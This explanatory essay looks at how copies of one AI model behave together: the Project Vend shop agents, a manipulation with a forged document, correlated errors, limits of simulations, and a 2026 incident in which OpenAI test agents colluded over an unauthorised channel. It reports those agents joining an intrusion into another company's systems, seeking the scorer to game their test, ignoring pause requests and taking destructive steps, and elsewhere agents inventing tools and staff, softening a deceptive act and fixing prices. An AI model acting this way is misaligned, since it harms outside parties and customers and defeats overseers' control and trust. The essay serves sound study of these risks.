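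Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model. Anthropic does not name the model behind Clothius.

Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that they added a manager because Claudius, like a helpful assistant, agreed when people asked for free items. They prompted a second agent, Seymour, as strongly as they could to care about profit. Seymour set goals such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents. Claudius ran as several parallel branches, one for each conversation, which shared a little memory so that customers still seemed to be talking to one agent.

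Seymour immediately acted like a tough executive. In one message, it demanded that Claudius get approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Despite this focus on profit, it made an arithmetic error in the same message, understating the shop's shortfall against its quarterly revenue target by $63.55.

### What the manager approved

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and in both cases the shop gave up the full price of the item.

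A shop can give fewer discounts and still lose more money through leniency. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and in one month gives ten discounts of 20% and two full refunds, which costs it $20 + $20 = $40. The next month it gives two discounts and six refunds, which costs $4 + $60 = $64. Discounts have fallen by 80%, as they did under Seymour, but the shop has lost $24 more. Anthropic does not publish the number of discounts, refunds or credits, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the real shop's losses from leniency rose or fell.

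The refunds and approvals are not necessarily evidence of poor judgement. A shop that sells more will usually refund more, and some customers deserve a refund. Claudius might also have rejected the worst requests before they reached Seymour. Still, Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

### How the two agents came to agree

Backlund recalled that Seymour was strict at first but would allow an exception when Claudius described a customer's difficult circumstances. After enough of these exchanges, the two agreed on whatever they were discussing. Petersson suspects that both were reverting to the default assistant character, because after hours of conversation their contexts held little but their own messages. On some nights they talked until morning and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude do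 in other long conversations with themselves.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a small example of a manager agent failing to check a claim from an agent it supervised. The report covers seven vending machines, none of which had made a meaningful profit. At one site, a chief-executive agent supervised two operations agents. Andon Labs does not name the site, but the setup and the manager's talk of an "empire" resemble Anthropic's. After a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent replied that this could bring in over $500 a month with zero risk, and promised to research it within two hours. The manager, which ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, repeated the figure and the claim of zero risk but left out the word "could". It congratulated everyone when the research had barely started.

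Over several months at this site, Andon Labs saw no operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the manager. The difference in rank produced nothing like the hostility of the simulated prison guards. But according to Backlund, Claudius often got its way by persuading the manager.

Sometimes neither agent noticed a problem with a deal. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The ban is well known as an oddity, so the model had probably encountered it in training. Neither agent checked whether the deal was legal, and the manager's instructions to pursue profit gave it no reason to.

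### What Anthropic credits for the improvement

The shop did much better in its second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic ranks procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt now required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering. This made prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. The inventory also showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect money before placing an order.

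These changes worked without a second agent reviewing Claudius's decisions. They put the relevant fact in Claudius's context when it had to decide, so although it still tended to say yes, the prices it agreed to covered its costs.

Clothius was also a success, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work. Claudius could concentrate on food and drink while Clothius made T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought. Seymour also had a separate role, judging Claudius's decisions, but Anthropic concluded that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

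That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because Anthropic also upgraded the model, improved the prompts and added tools over the same period. Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. More forceful prompting eventually stopped Seymour's overnight conversations, so Seymour's instructions caused at least part of its trouble.

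### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025; republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima) describes three weeks of the trial. The first version had no manager and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it declared a free-for-all. A colleague then got it to stop charging altogether by inventing a company rule. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

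After a week, the second version introduced Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Long then gave Claudius a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's approval power and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour accepted the supposed decision and everything was free again.

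Claudius had already accepted the forgery when it reached Seymour through Claudius. Seymour therefore judged the document with Claudius's account of it in its context, which would make it hard even for a different model to disagree. A rule that only a named person could change the shop's prices would probably have worked better. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause, that Claudius's context had filled up with so many instructions and conversations that it lost track of its goals. Since Seymour was introduced together with a newer model, it is unclear from the trial whether Seymour or the newer model accounts for the short period of discipline.

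### Manager and shopkeeper on newer models

Backlund reported that by 2026 both agents were running on the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work more sensibly. Seymour, the manager, handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius took the day-to-day requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision. Seymour had become useful by supervising less and doing work of its own, as Clothius did.

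The two could still interfere with each other's work. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and cheerfully reported that it had placed the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. The agents did not disagree about what to buy; Claudius just saw the message too late.

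Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, and Fortune (2026) reports on a café whose lead agent interviewed and hired a barista. In both accounts the agent mainly directs people, so neither provides much evidence of how well copies of one model check each other.

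Newer models may also have different faults. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. When it competed with other agents, it coordinated prices with them and raised the price of bottled water to $3. A manager running on that model would be unlikely to approve hundreds of giveaways, but it might not object to price-fixing.

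### Why copies make the same mistakes

Random sampling might seem to give copies independent judgement, since two copies can answer the same request differently. The trouble is that a model is more likely to go wrong on some requests than on others, and its copies go wrong on the same ones. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the model approves bad request *i*, and two copies judge each request separately, then

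*P*(both approve) = average of *p*ᵢ² = (average of *p*ᵢ)² + variance of *p*ᵢ

If the agents judged independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The second term, the variance, is the extra chance of a shared mistake, and it is large when a model is reliable on some kinds of request and easily fooled by others.

Suppose half the bad requests are blunt demands for free goods, which the shopkeeper approves 2% of the time, and half are sad stories, which it approves 58% of the time. Overall it approves 30% of bad requests. The table compares three managers that each approve 30% as well:

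| Manager | Bad requests both approve | Shopkeeper's mistakes that the manager lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the shopkeeper | 16.8% | 56% |
| Approves 30% of each kind | 9% | 30% |
| Approves 58% of blunt demands and 2% of sad stories | 1.2% | 4% |

All three managers do the job equally well when they work alone. The copy is the worst supervisor because it shares the shopkeeper's weakness for sad stories. A stricter prompt might lower the copy's 58%, as Andon Labs hoped Seymour's instructions would. Hearing the story from a shopkeeper pleading for an exception might raise it.

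The available measurements compare different models, not copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so shared correct answers did not count as similarity. Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. A stronger Claude model in Seymour's role might therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might not be much more independent of Claudius's.

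Even models from different developers often get the same questions wrong and choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, but that would not explain the broader pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

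Shared errors also limit the accuracy of voting. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Andon Labs found a similar problem in its shops, where agents ran on six different models and all were inclined to please customers. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. Another, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team and named its members. A manager running on another developer's model might therefore have been nearly as lenient with customers as Seymour was.

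Copies with the same prompt should share at least as many errors as two different models from one developer, but none of these studies measured copies in different roles. The studies also used exam questions, which have fixed answers, whereas whether a refund request is reasonable can depend on the customer. The research broadly supports Anthropic's explanation but does not show how much of Seymour's leniency came from sharing Claudius's weights.

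### What one shop cannot show

Project Vend had no comparison shop, because Anthropic never ran the second phase without Seymour, the manager agent, or with a different model in that role. The customers were mostly employees who enjoyed tricking the agents, so the mistakes they provoked may not be representative of those ordinary shoppers would cause. Because the two agents talked constantly, it is also impossible to tell whether they shared a blind spot from the start or one passed an opinion to the other.

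Researchers could run a better test using the shop's records. They could take several hundred requests that Claudius sent to Seymour, have people decide which deserved approval, and give the same requests to three new managers: a copy of Claudius with its prompt unchanged, a copy with Seymour's prompt, and a different model with Seymour's prompt. Each manager would judge every request twice in separate sessions, once from the customer's original message and once from Claudius's account of it.

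If the copy with Seymour's prompt caught as many bad requests as the other model did, the shared weights would not be the main problem. If the copy did much better when it read the customer's own words, a company could improve its supervision by showing the manager those words instead of the shopkeeper's account of them.

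## What simulations can show about deployed copies

A deployed copy of a model does work that somebody wants done, such as answering a firm's customers or writing its software. Most of the agents described so far ran instead in sandboxes, which researchers build, watch and can reset. These simulations don't directly show how deployed copies would behave. One could argue that a million copies in offices would get along because copies in a simulated village divided up the work peacefully, or that they would fight because of the hundreds of crimes in Emergence AI's Gemini town.

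Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. In a sandbox, copies of a model mostly cooperated (or fought).
2. They would do so again if researchers reran the same sandbox.
3. The researchers measured real cooperation (or conflict), and the copies' own tendencies produced it.
4. Other models, instructions, incentives and time spans would give the same result.
5. So deployed copies will cooperate (or fight).

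### Whether it would happen again

A result from one run may be a fluke. Li and Tao argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) that researchers often present a few chosen transcripts as proof of realism and say little about how much outcomes vary between runs. In *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, a Live Science article on Emergence AI's towns, computer scientist Adrian Kosowski warns against overinterpreting single runs. He thinks long tests of agents become science only when researchers can reproduce, perturb and explain what happened in them.

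Repetition helps, though slowly. Suppose copies stay united in all *n* runs of a world. The highest rate of splitting that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no split is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the copies never split in any run, the highest split rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Ten runs without a split therefore cannot rule out that the copies would split a quarter of the time, and most studies in this field have fewer than ten runs.

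Rare events matter more in deployment than in simulations because many more groups of copies are running. If one group in a thousand turned against its users, ten sandbox runs would have a 99% chance of missing it. A company running 100,000 groups should expect about a hundred cases.

### What produced the result

Even a repeatable result may come from the design of the sandbox. Li and Tao point out that the same population can behave very differently under different voting rules, moderation policies or recommendation algorithms. A researcher who looks only at the agents' conversations may mistake the platform's effects for the agents' social nature.

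In earlier experiments, agents given a list of possible partners labelled with their attributes strongly preferred partners like themselves. Alisch and colleagues had agents meet by talking instead, and similarity of personality hardly mattered. The platform also had a large effect on the agents' networks. Restricting agents to the public feed produced larger cliques and more lasting pairs, about as big a change as replacing all their personas with those from one of the other collections.

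Li and Tao also note that many decision rules can produce equally plausible text. An agent that writes "we should all share our grain" may be generous, may be repeating what others wrote, or may want grain because it has none.

Unity among copies can also mean either acting together or only acting alike. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish agents that assist users from agents that interact with one another. Two assistants that serve different users may never communicate, yet both may give the same bad advice because they share weights. A simulated town, where all the agents talk to one another, is a poor guide to how often this happens. Counting identical answers across separate users would be a better one.

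### Likeness to people is a different target

Many simulations are meant to imitate people. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* reports that AgentSociety (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) involves more than 10,000 agents, and AgentSociety's title presents it as a way to understand human behaviour and society. The natural test for such a project is whether its agents answer surveys and behave as people do. *From Individual to Society* (2024), another review of the field, calls this resemblance algorithmic fidelity and treats it as the source of the agents' value.

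A simulation could pass that test perfectly without showing how deployed copies would behave. Suppose 55% of people in a survey say they would report a colleague who padded an expense claim. Researchers give 1,000 agents the backgrounds of 1,000 real people, and 55% of the agents say the same. A company then deploys 1,000 copies of that model to check expenses, all with one prompt and no backgrounds, and 98% of them report the colleague. The simulation matched the survey, but its agents disagreed because they had different backgrounds, which the company's copies lack.

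A simulation may be more informative about deployed copies where it fails to match people. If the 1,000 agents had said yes 90% of the time despite their varied backgrounds, the extra agreement would probably reflect a bias in the model, which the company's copies would share. The excessive consensus that earlier studies found among agents discussing factual questions could reflect a similar bias.

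Alisch and colleagues compared their agent networks with data on face-to-face contact among volunteers at a conference. The agents matched the volunteers on several measures of contact but differed in the structure of their lasting ties. These results don't show whether either group would act as a bloc.

### Which way the sandbox distorts

Several features of sandboxes can distort how united copies look, and most of them can do so in either direction.

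| Feature of the sandbox | How copies could look too united | How copies could look too divided |
|---|---|---|
| One run per condition | A split that often occurs happens not to | One spectacular feud becomes the whole story |
| Personas modelled on people | Few agents have a reason to oppose the rest | The experimenters supply variety that a shared company prompt would not |
| Agents notice that it is a test | All of them put on their best manners | All of them treat the world as a game with villains |
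| Low stakes | Agreeing costs nothing | Hitting a neighbour costs nothing |
| Developers step in | They repair quarrels that would stop the run | They break up loops of agreement |
| Old models | Weak agents follow whoever speaks | Weak agents cannot organise anything |

Personas are probably the main reason copies in these simulations seem different from one another. Emergence AI wrote ten distinct characters for each town, whereas a company may give every copy the same instructions. But thousands of companies use the same model with different instructions, so copies at two companies may differ about as much as two characters in a simulated town. How well the simulations match deployment therefore depends on whether the question is about one company's copies or all of them.

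There is little evidence on test recognition. Copies learned the same cues in training, so they would tend to recognise a test together and change their behaviour together. This would make a sandbox population more uniform than copies working in varied settings. Agents that recognise a test can still misbehave. In the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI's agents knew they were in a test, and much of their misconduct came from guessing how it was scored.

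Low stakes weaken the evidence of both conflict and harmony. Agents in Project Sid lost nothing by talking, and agents in Emergence World risked little by throwing a punch. Deployed copies usually have nothing of their own to lose either, but their users do. A simulation without users leaves out the people a copy might betray.

Project Sid's developers intervened to keep a simulated society lively, whereas companies add monitors and filters to deployed agents to stop misconduct. The same copies may therefore show more variety, and more trouble, in a sandbox than in a product.

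Simulations with older models probably understate what copies can do together. Llama 2 agents on an empty grid could pass on a hashtag, while four Gemini agents later beat Minecraft together. Newer models have also been trained in teamwork, which older results can't reflect.

The length of a deployment is the hardest feature to reproduce in a simulation. The longest run described here lasted about twelve weeks, and most lasted hours. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that holds when an agent first goes into use may weaken once the agent has rewritten enough of its memory. A company that tests only new copies would not detect this weakening.

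### More runs or more worlds

Running one world many times says little about other worlds. If researchers study *k* settings and run each one *r* times, the typical error in their estimate of the average across all settings is

error = √(*s*² / *k* + *v*² / (*k* × *r*))

where *s* is how much results vary between settings and *v* is how much they vary between runs of one setting. Suppose the share of agents that cooperate varies by 20 percentage points between settings and by 10 between runs. Ten runs of one village give an error of about 20 points. One run each of ten different settings gives an error of about 7, for the same amount of computing.

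Repeated runs are still useful because only repetition can show that a pairing or a feud was more than luck, though Alisch and colleagues limit their own claims about stability to a single configuration. A claim about deployed copies also needs varied settings. The formula assumes that the settings are a fair sample of deployments, and ten simulated villages would not be.

### About 700 of 1,200

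In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during internal cybersecurity tests began communicating without permission, and many of them joined an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

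Seven hundred out of 1,200 sounds like a population divided against itself, but the share depends on whom one counts:

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents launched in these tests | Tens of thousands | At most about 4% |
| Agents that used the channel | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents that were already active in it when the intrusion began | 533 | Over 90% |

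Most of the agents in the top row never found the channel, so they could not choose whether to join. Many of the 500 that used the channel without joining probably had no chance to join either, because their runs ended too early or started too late. The bottom row best shows what agents did when they could join, and the copies in that row nearly all acted the same way.

Which agents were active in the shared channel depended more on their situation than on any character of their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in the channel. Agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the activity. An identical copy with an easier task would have finished and stopped.

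The agents seem to have joined more because they shared a problem than out of loyalty to other copies. METR had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and let it assign several motives to each. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about how the test was scored, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

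Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that the others could use, and METR noticed no free-riding. Sotala predicted this behaviour in 2012 for minds with a shared goal system. However, many of these agents believed that their own tasks were impossible, so they risked little. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

A small split remained among the agents. OpenAI describes some that withdrew because they judged the intrusion unethical, and others that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Some agents ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. One asked the group whether it could email an outside researcher for access to data, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Of roughly 1,300 transcripts, it found three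 to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

Copies that see the same objection can weigh it differently, though it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance. Running the model a hundred times on the exact context of an agent that refused would show whether that agent's history made it refuse or whether any copy would occasionally do so. OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, even for its own researchers, so very few people could run this check.

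It is also unclear how much the shared weights contributed. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI searched for agents that had used the channel and gathered 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, or about 10%, were Sol's. If those figures are comparable, roughly 60% of the research model's agents that used the channel joined the intrusion, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The gap could mean that models differ in how readily they join, or only that Sol's agents were active at other times. METR noticed that agents immediately understood one another's very terse messages, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. OpenAI suspects that training in legitimate teamwork had taught its models to look for collaborators.

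A single incident also cannot show whether agents joined because they shared an inclination or because they influenced one another. About 90% would join if each agent had a 90% chance of joining on its own, or if few would join alone but almost all followed once others had begun. Participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a success, which fits influence, although every agent was also reacting to the same good news. One agent that knew the intrusion was outside its task continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it".

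### Copies that work together on purpose

The incident happened in a test that used a model OpenAI never meant to release and weaker safeguards than its products have. In ordinary use, OpenAI provides a tool that lets copies delegate work to one another within a single task. Customers want this cooperation, so it shows that copies can pool their work, but not what they would do against a customer's wishes.

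METR's investigation was itself a deployment of this kind. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, and each agent often managed others. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports no feuds among them, and there was little reason to expect any, since they were all working for METR on the same question.

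The failures of METR's analysis agents were closer to those of Anthropic's manager and shopkeeper agents. One agent described a plainly deceptive act in mild terms. When METR asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first may have overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either agent was lying, but acknowledges that it might not have noticed. The model doing the analysis had taken part in the incident, and METR worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage it to collude. Customers of such a system are more likely to encounter agents that miss the same problems than agents that rebel or quarrel.

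OpenAI also found that, with the same weights and tasks, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The company has an interest in that result, and the figure measures breaking in, not joining others. Still, the effect is much larger than most differences between agents reported in this field.

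### The best case for sandboxes, and against them

Sandboxes are the only places where researchers can hold the weights fixed, change one thing and start again. Such experiments showed that Project Sid's villagers needed social awareness to specialise, and that an agent given another's memory starts to act like it. Sandboxes can also refute general claims. If copies of one model attack one another in a simulated town, then copies do not always get along, even though the town is artificial. In the Live Science article, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University recommends treating Emergence World as a way to explore what is possible, not as a forecast. The test of the July agents suggests that these possibilities deserve attention, since it showed, before the model reached any customer, that its copies could organise themselves.

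The argument against using simulations to predict how deployed copies will behave is that the results vary too widely to be useful. Copies have cooperated, fought and ignored each other, depending on the model, the prompt and the simulated environment. If a change of software can make a behaviour a hundred times more or less common, a company can infer almost nothing about the rate in its own product from the rate in a simulated village. Also, unlike in deployments, nobody outside the simulations depends on the agents.

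The first case is stronger for claims about what copies can do or why they do it, and the second for claims about what deployed copies will usually do, which are the claims people most want to make.

### An experiment inside a working company

One study could narrow the gap between simulation and deployment by using a company's working agents, each of which buys supplies for a different client. With the clients' consent, researchers would assign the agents to groups of 20 and give each agent a small real budget, which the researchers would refund. Each agent would keep its existing prompt, tools and months of memory, so it would have few clues that anything was unusual.

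A message then proposes that all the agents reveal the highest price their clients would pay, so that everyone's orders go through faster. An agent that agrees helps the group at its client's expense. The researchers decide in advance to count disclosures in the logs, so nobody has to judge whether an agent sounded cooperative. They vary the conditions as follows:

- Agents either see one another's replies or see only the proposal.
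- The group runs on one model or on several.
- Agents keep their long memories or start with none.
- The choice appears in real work or in a simulated village, with the same payoffs.

The average number of agents that agree matters less than how it varies between groups. If each agent agrees with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between the decisions of two agents in the same group, then for groups of *n*

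variance of the number agreeing = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If 20 agents each agree with probability *p* = 0.5, an average of 10 will agree, whether or not their decisions are correlated. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so between 8 and 12 agents would agree in most groups. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 7.2. Only then do the agents form a bloc, with nearly all or almost none of them agreeing in many groups.

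If the correlation appeared only when agents could read one another's replies, their influence on one another would explain it. If it was also higher in groups of copies than in mixed groups, sharing a model would matter too. If long memories lowered it, they would be making copies behave less alike. If the village version gave nearly the same answers as the real one, researchers could rely more on cheaper simulations, at least for choices of this kind.

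The study would still be too small to detect the rarest and perhaps most important cases. If none of 200 groups agreed unanimously, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, and a company with 100,000 groups might have 1,500 that agreed unanimously.
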